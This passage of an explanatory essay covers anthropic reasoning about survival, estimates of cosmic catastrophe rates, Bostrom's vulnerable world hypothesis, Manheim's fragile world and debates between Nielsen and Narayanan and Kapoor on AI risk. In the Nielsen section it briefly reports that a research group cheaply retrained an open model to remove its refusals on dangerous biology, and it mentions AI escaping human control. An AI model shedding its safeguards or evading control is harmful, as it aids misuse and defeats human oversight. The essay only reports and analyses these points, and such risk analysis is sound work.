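| Rule | How to reason | Chance that the world is fragile |
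|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling assumption | Pick a possible world by its prior probability, then treat yourself as a random observer in it | 3% |
| Self-indication assumption | Do the same, but give extra weight to worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain | 3% |
| Full non-indexical conditioning | Ask how likely each hypothesis makes it that someone with exactly your memories exists | 3% |
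| Time-first sampling | Pick a moment in history, then pick a world that has observers at that moment, keeping the prior odds | 50% |

Each rule has odd consequences in some cases. For example, the self-sampling assumption implies that people who learn they were born early in history should expect fewer people to follow them. This is known as the doomsday argument. *Anthropics* objects that full non-indexical conditioning is inconsistent over time, because the probability a person expects to hold later can differ from the one they hold now. But these problems don't justify Ana's 50%.

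Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, explains the agreement with an example in which the Cold War carried either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, each equally likely. Self-sampling and self-indication start from different probabilities, because self-indication gives less weight to worlds that may lose half their people. Once we learn that humanity survived, both give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. The two rules give different answers only when the worlds that still fit the evidence have different populations.

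Time-first sampling does support Ana. The economist Philip Trammell described it in the discussion under Rose's post to show what a defender of the anthropic shadow would have to assume, and he didn't think anyone endorsed it. Its weakness is that it takes survival to the present as given when estimating how likely that survival was.

The result changes somewhat if there are very many inhabited planets, either all fragile or all robust. Somebody will then survive five crises either way. Suppose that equal numbers of people live before and after the crises on any planet that survives. In a fragile universe, only 3% of all observers live after their planet's fifth crisis, compared with 49% in a robust one. Under self-sampling, Ana should therefore still lower her probability of fragility from 50% to about 6% when she finds herself living after five crises.

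She would stay at 50% only if she limited the group she might have belonged to to observers who live after their own planet's fifth crisis. Crisford calls this choice arbitrary and asks what "the same point in history" could mean for an alien species. He also notes that Bostrom, a co-author of the shadow paper, had argued in an earlier book that conclusions that depend heavily on the choice of group are not scientifically rigorous.

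Philosophers still dispute whether the existence of life is evidence at all or something to assume from the start, according to *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026). On human survival, though, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) supports the critics. If Alice survives a catastrophe, her survival is some evidence that a large share of humanity did too. Ana's refusal to update depends on a rule that hardly anyone defends, and 3% is a much better answer than 50%.

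### Evidence that doesn't depend on survival

Some evidence avoids the dispute. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) estimated how often cosmic events permanently destroy planets. They agreed with Ana that Earth's survival can't answer this, so they used the date Earth formed. If such events were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and most civilisations would arise on planets that formed early. Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 95% confidence that these events happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average, and with 99.9% confidence less than once every 1.1 billion years.

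Kent (2005) objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that frequent catastrophes would not mean that most civilisations arose early. He withdrew the paper two days later, and Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him in the extended version of their paper for spotting loopholes in the first. Thomas thinks arguing from the Earth's formation date is unnecessary. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang give a limit of once in 4.5 billion years at the same 95% level. The two limits differ by less than a factor of two, and under either, the chance of such an event in the next century is below one in 20 million. Like the limit on natural extinction, neither covers nuclear war or engineered microbes.

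Other planets provide a more direct check. Some physicists have worried that a tiny black hole, or a lump of exotic "strange" matter, could consume Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that all the planets from Mercury to Neptune have survived for 4.6 billion years, and people could have existed to notice if one of the others had been destroyed. This check fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of empty space. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived, and the formation date therefore matters most for that case.

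For more familiar hazards, Ćirković and colleagues recommend evidence from beyond Earth and from smaller events. Astronomers can use telescopes to count nearby asteroids and exploding stars in other galaxies. Lunar craters last much longer than those on Earth, although they are hard to date. An asteroid too small to threaten humanity leaves a crater and people who can study it, so researchers can measure how often small asteroids hit and extrapolate to large ones. One problem with this extrapolation is that nobody knows exactly how large an impact would have had to be to prevent humans from evolving.

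Smaller failures can also reveal a danger even when the record is clean. A commenter on *Anthropically Blind*, a 2023 post against the shadow argument, imagined several coins that kill you only if they all land the wrong way. Suppose that in five nuclear crises the warning system failed three times and the officer on duty made a serious mistake twice, but never in the same crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that both happen in the next crisis is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, even though none of the five crises led to nuclear war. This is a good reason for Ana to study near misses like Petrov's. But as the post's author replied, it has nothing to do with the shadow, because the calculation would be the same if the coins opened a box with a diamond in it instead of killing you.

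### What this changes for Ana and Ben

The example of the five crises makes the dispute look more important than it is, because it assumes a 50% chance of extinction per crisis, which is far more than most people with a fragile world view believe. Ana's hazard rate is 0.22% a year. At that rate, humanity would have had an 83% chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945. At Ben's rate, the chance would have been 99.9%. Someone who started with even odds between the two rates should now give Ana's 45% and Ben's 55%. If the shadow argument were correct, that person would stay at 50%, so for the nuclear age the dispute changes the probability of each rate by about five percentage points.

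It matters more for natural risk, where the record is long enough for survival to be strong evidence. If Ana could set that record aside, the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from it would lose most of its support. But she has little reason to, and Thomas argues that even the modest corrections for this bias that they tested were unnecessary.

Unlike extinction, collapse leaves survivors who can describe it. The historical record includes the Black Death and the fall of the Aztec state, and it would probably include any past global collapse too. Ana and Ben disagree most about whether 40% or 2% of global collapses would be permanent, and the shadow argument doesn't support either estimate.

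## Could new technology expose a weakness that history has not?

About half of Ana's 20% comes from dangers nobody has faced yet, while Ben assigns those dangers only 0.05%. History can't show whether Ana or Ben is right, so Ana needs an argument about inventions that don't exist yet.

### An urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he credits luck rather than wise policy.

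His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Szilard could not have known then that a bomb would need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, governments might have banned research in nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered how to make it, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. A few people would have used the bomb out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened, and they would have destroyed many cities.

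According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, especially when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely: many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

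Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. This is far milder than an existential catastrophe. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period may have killed 19% of the world's population, and humanity recovered. Ben could therefore accept the hypothesis and still keep his low estimate of background risk, provided he thinks the world would recover again. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

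He describes four ways in which a technology could expose the world:

| What goes wrong | Who causes it | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Individuals or small groups | A nuclear bomb made from everyday materials |
| Using destructive power becomes attractive | A few powerful states | Weapons that make it safe to strike first |
| Small harms add up | Millions of ordinary people | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
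| A technology hides a danger | People who expect it to be safe | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

No single remedy works for all four. A government with perfect surveillance could stop a lone bomber, but that would not make its rivals disarm. Surveillance also doesn't help against a danger that nobody suspects. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. Luckily, physicists had made no such mistake in an earlier calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere.

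### From possible to used

A dangerous technology can devastate the world only if someone discovers it before others have a defence, and enough people are both able and willing to use it. Comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn leaves out these conditions and makes disaster look inevitable, since anyone who keeps drawing will eventually take out every ball, including the dangerous ones.

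In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that inventors don't draw blindly from the urn. Each technology builds on earlier ones, so he thinks researchers could map which inventions lead to which and find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can't recite the specification of every part but knows which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. Bostrom allows for some foresight too. He suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour, and recommends slowing down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. But a good map of dangerous inventions would also help anyone looking for them. Szilard faced the same problem when he tried to persuade other physicists not to publish on chain reactions, because explaining his reasons spread the idea further.

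Whether a technology is a black ball also depends partly on what people have already invented. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) points out that a pathogen can be deadly to one population and harmless to another that has immunity, and that long-range missiles threaten a country less if it already has a working shield. He adds that some technologies might be so hard to defend against that no order of discovery would make them safe.

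Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would seek mass destruction despite any deterrent. At one in a million, a world of eight billion has 8,000 such people. If everyone could make a weapon that destroys a city, those 8,000 would be more than enough to devastate civilisation. But if making it takes a skill that only one person in 10,000 has, 800,000 people could make the weapon, and on average 0.8 of them would want to. The chance that at least one such person exists is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^800,000, or about 55%. If skilled people are a tenth as likely as others to want mass destruction, the chance falls to about 8%. One person would be enough to devastate civilisation only if a single weapon could do worldwide damage.

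Persuading some of these people to change their minds would reduce the risk only slightly. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut it by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would need. It could be anywhere from one to many thousands. Halving the group changes its size by a factor of two, while the uncertainty covers several factors of ten. In most cases, then, either the remaining half would still be enough to carry out the attack, or the original group would already have been too small.

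Ćirković thinks policy should look at what makes people want destruction. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names this idea after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the idea matters for Bostrom's remedies. Bostrom's most extreme example of preventive policing is a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors constantly. If oppression makes people want to destroy civilisation, such a system could create more of the people it was meant to stop.

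Bostrom acknowledges the risk of tyranny and doesn't conclude that the world should build such a system. He argues that waiting until a danger is clear may leave too little time to respond. Reliable surveillance would take many years to set up, but within days of a discovery's publication, a blogger might explain how to misuse it. Agreements between countries are also slow. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear weapons could annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

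All of this makes a good case that the present order could not cope with certain technologies if they existed. It doesn't show how likely they are to exist, and Ana's figure for unknown dangers remains a guess.

### Collapse without a black ball

Civilisation might also fail without anyone inventing a terrible weapon. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) argues that ordinary, useful technologies can together become dangerous as people depend on more of them. (This hypothesis is much narrower than a fragile world view, which can rest on any kind of danger.) A farming family once needed a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from neighbours if one of these failed. A modern farm may need satellite navigation, computer chips and software on distant servers, and the failure of any one could affect thousands of farms at once.

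Manheim starts from a simple model of a system that fails if any part fails. If part *i* has a chance *F*ᵢ of failing in a year, the system's chance of failing that year is 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). With ten parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, this is about 10%. With a hundred such parts, it is 63%.

This model leaves out backups. If each of the hundred parts has an independent, equally reliable backup, the chance that a part and its backup both fail is one in 10,000, and the chance that the whole system fails drops from 63% to about 1%. But a backup is useless if the same event disables both it and the original part. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that thought they had several sources of metallic paint found that their suppliers all bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut down.

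Companies have too little reason to look for such weak points. A firm can lose no more than its own value, however much damage its failure does to everyone else, so it spends less on safety than would be best for society. Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety may make the eventual failure worse. If failures become rarer without disappearing, engineers have longer to build new systems on top of a hidden weakness. By the time the weakness causes a breakdown, companies may have scrapped the older equipment, and the workers who knew how to use it may have retired.

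Manheim's full hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He lists assumptions that, if false, would refute this, including that people can't reliably find weak points in advance and that economic growth never makes resources so abundant that spare capacity becomes cheap. He also says the risk is probably not critical yet.

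The internet is a difficult case for Manheim's argument, because computer networks keep working when individual machines fail. He replies that engineers designed them to survive the failures they expected. The rapid recovery of trade in 2020 is also difficult for his argument, since few people had planned for that particular shock. These examples are good evidence against the claim that growing complexity must end in collapse, but weaker evidence against the more modest claim that hidden connections can turn a medium-sized shock into a very large one, as happened to the banks in 2008.

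Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, support the modest version. They observe that early research on global catastrophes often equated the risk with the hazard, such as an asteroid or a warmer climate, and neglected how the world would respond. Such research would miss the danger Manheim describes, because any of several ordinary hazards could set off the collapse. Manheim's remedy also differs from Bostrom's. Better policing can't prevent a disaster that nobody intends, so Manheim recommends investing more in technologies that make important systems resilient.

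### Nielsen on faster discovery

AI could greatly speed up the invention of new technologies, which Bostrom compares to drawing balls from an urn. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes this the main reason to worry about artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. Most of the debate is about whether such systems would escape human control. Nielsen takes that danger seriously, but notes that even a perfectly obedient system could help a doomsday cult. He thinks loss of control is only one case of a larger problem, which is how much power these systems would give to whoever directs them.

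He argues that no one can separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge, because a deep understanding of nature provides both. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo the training. For a few hundred dollars, a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an openly available language model to give far more help with dangerous biology. Armies and some companies would also want versions without the restrictions.

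Nielsen's version of the vulnerable world hypothesis is more extreme than Bostrom's. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple ways to kill most of humanity, whereas Bostrom's black ball could be expensive and difficult to make. Nielsen thinks such recipes probably exist but admits he can't prove it. He describes a long email exchange with someone he greatly respects who thought the opposite and couldn't prove that either. He suspects that training explains much of the difference, because physicists and chemists have learned how much power can be hidden in ordinary matter, while economists have a better sense of scarcity and cost.

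This argument makes it harder to separate background risk from AI risk. If people use AI to discover a weapon and then use the weapon themselves, the catastrophe could count as either. Ana has to choose one category to avoid counting the same danger twice.

Nielsen thinks the strongest reply is that humanity will deal with new dangers as it has with old ones, by allowing innovation and fixing problems as they arise. When chemicals damaged the ozone layer, countries agreed to phase them out, and when nuclear weapons spread, they negotiated a non-proliferation treaty. Nielsen accepts that this approach has worked well. For every asbestos or leaded petrol, he writes, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He expects it to keep working for a while with AI, so people who worry will mostly seem to have been wrong.

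He answers that the approach works only if dangers arrive slowly enough for institutions to keep up. The non-proliferation treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and the ozone agreement came 13 years after chemists first published their warning. Suppose a serious new danger appears every 20 years and the world takes ten years to bring each one under control. The average number of uncontrolled dangers at any time is then 10/20, or a half. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and institutions don't speed up, the average rises to five. If AI also cuts the response time from ten years to one, the average falls back to a half.

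So the disagreement is largely about whether defence would speed up as much as discovery. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen argues that it would not, because defence often requires a whole society to coordinate. His example is fire, which one person can start for free, while the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still suffered $55 billion in losses. Societies developed that protection over generations through building codes, better materials, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by inventing a safe match.

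The example also gives Ben some support, since fires burn down whole cities less often than they once did. Although Nielsen warns of ruin, he writes that without superintelligence he would have considerable faith in people's ability to respond to problems as they come up. He also thinks it is more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could do terrible damage but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, at enormous expense, and he thinks biotechnology is now bringing very large-scale destruction within reach of smaller groups.

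### The case for adaptation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the strongest version of the robust world view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but slowly enough for people to adjust. A new ability in the laboratory has little effect until someone turns it into a product and organisations change how they work. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely shown up in productivity figures, because factories needed new layouts before it saved much. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They expect this however fast AI methods improve, so rapid progress since 2025 does not by itself refute them.

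People adopt new technology most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which did not help warn the doctor. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for similar reasons.

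Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Nielsen that training models to refuse is a weak defence against deliberate misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or for fraud. They want the main defences to be email filters, secure software and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. They also expect AI to help defenders find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers discover them.

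Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning, the central aim of AI policy. The main alternative is to keep powerful AI in few hands. They consider that brittle because one leaked model or cheaper training method would defeat it, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. Most resilience measures, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections, would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about AI.

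The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the risks. He argued that AI has abilities that surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The case for safety then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

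Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, repairing software faster and testing it automatically. The testing tools could find far more flaws than people could, and attackers could use them for free too, but they came to be used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restrictions on AI would gain only a few months, because openly available models are not far behind the best closed ones.

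The evidence that defences would arrive in time is much thinner for physical dangers than for software. A software company can send one repair to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do that for people's immune systems or the ventilation in their buildings. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker who wants to use a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act now to make all three harder to get. This is sensible, but it shows only that defence is possible.

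In slides on the original paper, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." Kapoor and Narayanan are less reassuring in the 2026 essay, where they call government policy on resilience underwhelming and warn that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to be forced into harsher, less effective measures. So the robust world they describe is partly a recommendation, and Ben can't treat it as a forecast unless he also expects governments to follow it.

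Other critics question the comparison with past technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. She thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. AI may well do that, but a technology could change human life completely without making civilisation easier to destroy.

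Nielsen, like Narayanan and Kapoor, wants stronger defences throughout society. On what to do, the three are closer to each other than to the companies that rely on training models to behave. Nielsen and the other two disagree about whether those defences can be ready soon enough and whether some weapons would defeat any defence.

### Why has nobody done it yet?

It is odd that so few people have tried to destroy civilisation if it is so easy to do. States have deliberately killed millions, but no individual or small group has ever killed a million people in one attack. Ben takes this as a sign that the world is sturdier than Ana thinks, and some people who find the vulnerable world hypothesis obviously true admit they can't explain it. Selection effects don't explain the absence of such attacks, since billions of people would have survived to record one.

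The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people would try to end the world. By the mid-1990s it had attracted more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and its leaders had moved from predicting the end of the world to trying to cause it. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and carried out several attacks, which killed dozens of people and harmed thousands. Ben notes how little the group achieved despite its wealth and determination. Ana notes that it failed because its members lacked competence, which Nielsen fears AI will supply. Nielsen observes that people who want to bring about an apocalypse often suffer from serious mental illness and are rarely very capable.

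The earlier arithmetic explains much of the puzzle. If one person in a million wants mass destruction and one in 10,000 has the skill, we should expect fewer than one person in the world to have both, even before considering the money, materials and secrecy required. Ana and Ben should therefore both expect a history with almost no such attacks. They disagree about what would happen if the skill became common. The expected number of people with both the desire and the skill could then rise from 0.8 towards 8,000, unless other obstacles remained. Nielsen expects superintelligence to remove many of today's obstacles to scientific work and to run into new ones.

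Several states, by contrast, have had nuclear weapons for decades. They have mostly held back from using them because they had a great deal to lose. They built the weapons out of the same interest in survival, since a threat of total destruction deters attack. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to retaliate even if its leaders were already dead. Eighty-one years without another nuclear attack is evidence that deterrence can work between governments that want to survive, but it is little evidence that deterrence would work on people who don't want to live.

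Ana and Ben could learn more from failed plots than from the absence of successful ones. If attackers' lack of skill has protected the world and AI is removing that protection, attempts should become more frequent and more competent before one succeeds on a large scale. If policing and the difficulty of getting materials matter more, better advice from AI should change little. Hardly anyone could check this at present because, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain, there is very little research on how attackers use AI.

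## Why does the world look stable to some people and precarious to others?

Researchers have found that people's wealth, health and neighbourhood safety are only weakly related to their general beliefs about the world. Many psychologists would have guessed, as Ben and Ana do, that these beliefs reflect how life has treated people. Ben suspects that Ana sees the world as fragile because life has treated her badly, and Ana suspects that Ben has simply been lucky.

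### Twenty-six beliefs

Until recently, psychologists had studied only a few primal world beliefs, such as the belief that the world is just. In *Primal World Beliefs*, Clifton, Baker and colleagues (2018) tried to find all the important ones. They collected 1,727 descriptions of the world from sacred texts, novels, films, speeches and philosophical treatises, and more than 80,000 tweets that began with phrases such as "The world is". They also reviewed the most common adjectives in American English, consulted scholars in the United States and China, and held discussion groups with Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists. They then listed 38 candidate beliefs and chose 25 to measure.

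Clifton and colleagues then wrote 234 statements, about nine for each candidate, and asked 930 Americans how far they agreed with each one. They used factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. They expected a handful of groups, because many of the statements were vague and most described the world either favorably or unfavorably, but they found 22. Most of these belonged to one of three broader beliefs: that the world is Safe, that it is Enticing (full of beautiful and interesting things), and that it is Alive (full of purpose). Above these three was a general belief that the world is Good, which brings the total to 26. *The higher order structure of primal world beliefs* describes a German version of the questionnaire, in which 592 people's answers showed the same four broad beliefs and suggested three more.

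The belief that the world is Stable, as opposed to fragile, is one of seven narrower beliefs that make up Safe. Four of the seven resemble questions that Ana and Ben have been arguing about:

| Belief | Opposite | Similar question about civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Dangerous | How common are serious threats? |
| Stable | Fragile | How much does it take to bring things down? |
| Regenerative | Degenerative | Do things recover after going wrong? |
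| Progressing | Declining | Is the danger growing or shrinking? |

A low score on Stable might make a person more inclined towards a fragile world view, but the two are only loosely alike. The questionnaire measures Stable with four statements. One is "It takes a lot for things to fall apart", and the other three describe things as delicate or easily ruined. Someone could agree that things are delicate while thinking of marriages and careers, without considering civilisation. Primal world beliefs also concern what is typical of most things, whereas an existential catastrophe would be extremely unusual. Ana could think that most things are sturdy and still fear one engineered virus.

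### Do these beliefs change?

Clifton and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 398 of the same people again after 19 months. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 for Safe and 0.59 for Stable, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With these correlations, someone who used a person's first score to guess whether their second would be above or below average would be right about 77% of the time for Safe and 70% for Stable, compared with 50% by chance. Clifton and colleagues note that the broad beliefs were about as steady as major personality traits.

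The lower figure for Stable may owe more to the questionnaire than to changes of mind. Over only two weeks, in a different group, the correlation for Stable was 0.63, hardly higher than over 19 months. Few people can have revised their view of the world in a fortnight, so much of the inconsistency probably comes from measuring a belief with just four statements. (Some people in the two-week group answered carelessly, which may have lowered its figure too.)

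The 19 months included the American presidential election of 2016, and the second survey began the day after a terrorist attack in Manchester. Several participants wrote that these events had darkened their answers. The high correlation doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that people stayed in roughly the same order. If everyone had become gloomier by the same amount, the correlation would still have been perfect. Lansford, Gorla and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of Young Adults' Primal World Beliefs in Eight Countries*, cite more useful evidence from research that found the belief that the world is dangerous did not increase during Covid-19, although the world had become more dangerous. Ana and Ben seem fairly typical in having come out of the pandemic with the views they held before it.

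The retests suggest that people have settled opinions about "most things" and don't just answer such vague statements according to their mood, since moods don't usually last 19 months. Clifton and colleagues also tested the role of mood by asking 219 people about their beliefs and their mood, in one order or the other. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.46 with the belief that the world is Good when the beliefs came first, and about 0.31 when the mood questions did. This suggests that thinking about the world affects people's mood, which would explain part of the link between the two. It is weaker evidence than the retests, though, because with so few people the difference could be chance.

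It is harder to tell whether the beliefs have any effect. People who saw the world as Safe scored lower on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset (a correlation of −0.44). Clifton and colleagues suggest that a nervous person may be responding sensibly to a world she believes is dangerous. But an anxious temperament could equally make the world look dangerous, and the researchers leave the question open.

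### Hard lives and dark views

Kerry, White and colleagues (2023), in *Despite popular intuition, positive world beliefs poorly reflect several objective indicators of privilege*, tested the kind of guess that Ana and Ben made about each other. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, the team asked 494 members of the public and 486 psychology researchers to predict how strongly certain beliefs would correlate with circumstances such as income and neighbourhood safety. They then compared the predictions with the answers of 14,481 people. The psychology researchers' typical prediction was too high in all 12 comparisons, and on average ten times too high.

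Some results were the opposite of what people expected. Women were slightly more likely than men to see the world as safe, and people with cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease, were slightly more likely than healthy volunteers to see it as good. Jeremy Clifton, who leads the research project, admitted that he had been completely wrong about whether his mother saw the world as safe. He compares these beliefs to lenses through which people see events, rather than mirrors that reflect their past.

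Trauma is a partial exception. People who had experienced it in childhood tended to see the world as somewhat less safe. Kerry and colleagues also surveyed 44 people who had caused an accident that killed or badly injured someone. This group saw the world as substantially worse, less safe and less just than the comparison group did, but all 44 had sought out a support group, so they may have been more troubled than others with the same experience. *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness on Emotional Distress* cites a study in which Holocaust survivors saw the world as only moderately less benevolent than similar people who had not been through the Holocaust.

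Surveys of adults might miss the effect of growing up somewhere dangerous, because people forget or reinterpret their childhoods. Lansford and colleagues avoided this problem by following 1,215 children in Colombia, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. They recorded how dangerous each neighbourhood was, how much the family earned and how the parents behaved while the children were between 8 and 16. At about age 22, the 816 participants still in the study answered questions about their primal world beliefs.

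Children who described their parents as loving and accepting were more likely to see the world as Safe when they were young adults. This warmth was the only clear predictor. Dangerous neighbourhoods, family poverty and harsh parenting, such as hitting and shouting, did not predict who saw the world as Safe. The effect of warmth was small. Children one standard deviation above average in reported warmth later scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on Safe. Guessing from warmth alone whether someone was above or below average on Safe would be right about 56% of the time.

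Even this need not mean that warm parents cause the belief. A cheerful child may describe her parents more kindly at ten and the world more kindly at 22, and genes shared by parents and children could influence both the parents' warmth and the child's belief. Only about 9% of the variation in Safe was between the cultural groups in the study, and the rest was between people within the same group. Lansford and colleagues did not analyse Stable, so the causes of that belief are even less clear.

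Ben should therefore give up his theory about Ana's past, and she should give up hers about his. Neither of them gains an argument from this. If people's beliefs hardly reflect the dangers they have personally met, Ana's sense of fragility is poor evidence about how dangerous the world is, but so is Ben's sense that it is sturdy. (Whether such origins should make either of them doubt a considered view is a further question.)

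### Which dangers, and whose politics?

Psychologists long believed that conservatives see the world as more dangerous than liberals do. Much of the evidence came from an older questionnaire on belief in a dangerous world, whose statements were mainly about society falling apart. Clifton and colleagues gave a version of it to 122 people along with their own questionnaire. Scores on the older measure correlated most strongly with the belief that the world is getting worse (0.72). The correlation was 0.67 with the belief that the world is physically dangerous and only 0.39 with the belief that it is fragile. A man who thinks moral standards are collapsing could therefore score as very fearful even if he feels safe walking home at midnight.

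In *Belief in a Dangerous World Does Not Explain Substantial Variance in Political Attitudes* (2022), Clifton and Kerry tested the old assumption that people who see the world as dangerous tend to be conservative. Using a broader measure of danger with more than 5,000 people, most of them American, they found almost no relation. The belief that the world is Hierarchical, meaning that people, animals and things can be ranked by real differences in worth, predicted politics far better. In the 2018 data, its association with conservatism was 0.48 after Clifton and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education and income.

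Conservatives and liberals still worry about different things. A conservative who fears crime and a liberal who fears climate change can get the same score on a questionnaire that adds up all their fears. To explain the difference between them, we need a theory of how people select what to fear.

### Four pictures of nature

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to fear partly according to how they think society should work. In *Cultural Theory* (1990), Michael Thompson, Richard Ellis and Wildavsky linked four social outlooks to four pictures of nature, drawing on the work of the ecologist C. S. Holling. Each picture shows a ball resting on a surface. The ball represents the state of the natural world, and a push represents a shock or human interference. The shape of the surface determines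 whether the ball rolls back to where it started.

| Surface | What happens after a push | Social outlook |
|---|---|---|
| A deep bowl | The ball always rolls back | Individualist |
| The top of an upturned bowl | The smallest push sends it away for good | Egalitarian |
| A hollow with a rim | It returns after a small push but not after a large one | Hierarchist |
| A flat table | It may roll anywhere | Fatalist |

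According to the theory, people's social commitments draw them to the picture of nature that supports their way of life, rather than their view of nature determining their politics. Individualists want people to be free to experiment and make deals, which is easier to defend if nature forgives mistakes. Egalitarians distrust large companies and differences of power, and if nature is about to topple, everyone has to show restraint together and nobody should take risks for private profit. Hierarchists value rules and expertise, which are necessary if nature is safe only within a rim, because someone has to work out where the rim is and keep people away from it. Fatalists feel that others control their lives, and if the ball rolls at random, there is little point in planning.

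Ana's and Ben's estimates both fit the picture of the hollow with a rim, in which the world recovers from shocks up to a certain size. This is true even though Ana at first seems to belong with the egalitarians and Ben with the individualists. Ana accepts that the world recovered from Covid-19, and Ben gives a far larger shock a 5% chance of causing a global collapse. They disagree about how high the rim is, which the pictures don't show.

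The outlooks fit some policy proposals better than others. Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly through trial and error and the ability to recover, rather than by trying to prevent every danger. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly emphasize resilience to AI. Bostrom's suggestion that the world may need much stronger policing to survive certain inventions would suit a hierarchist, but an egalitarian who fears fragile systems might find that remedy worse than most risks. These matches don't explain why the three writers hold their views.

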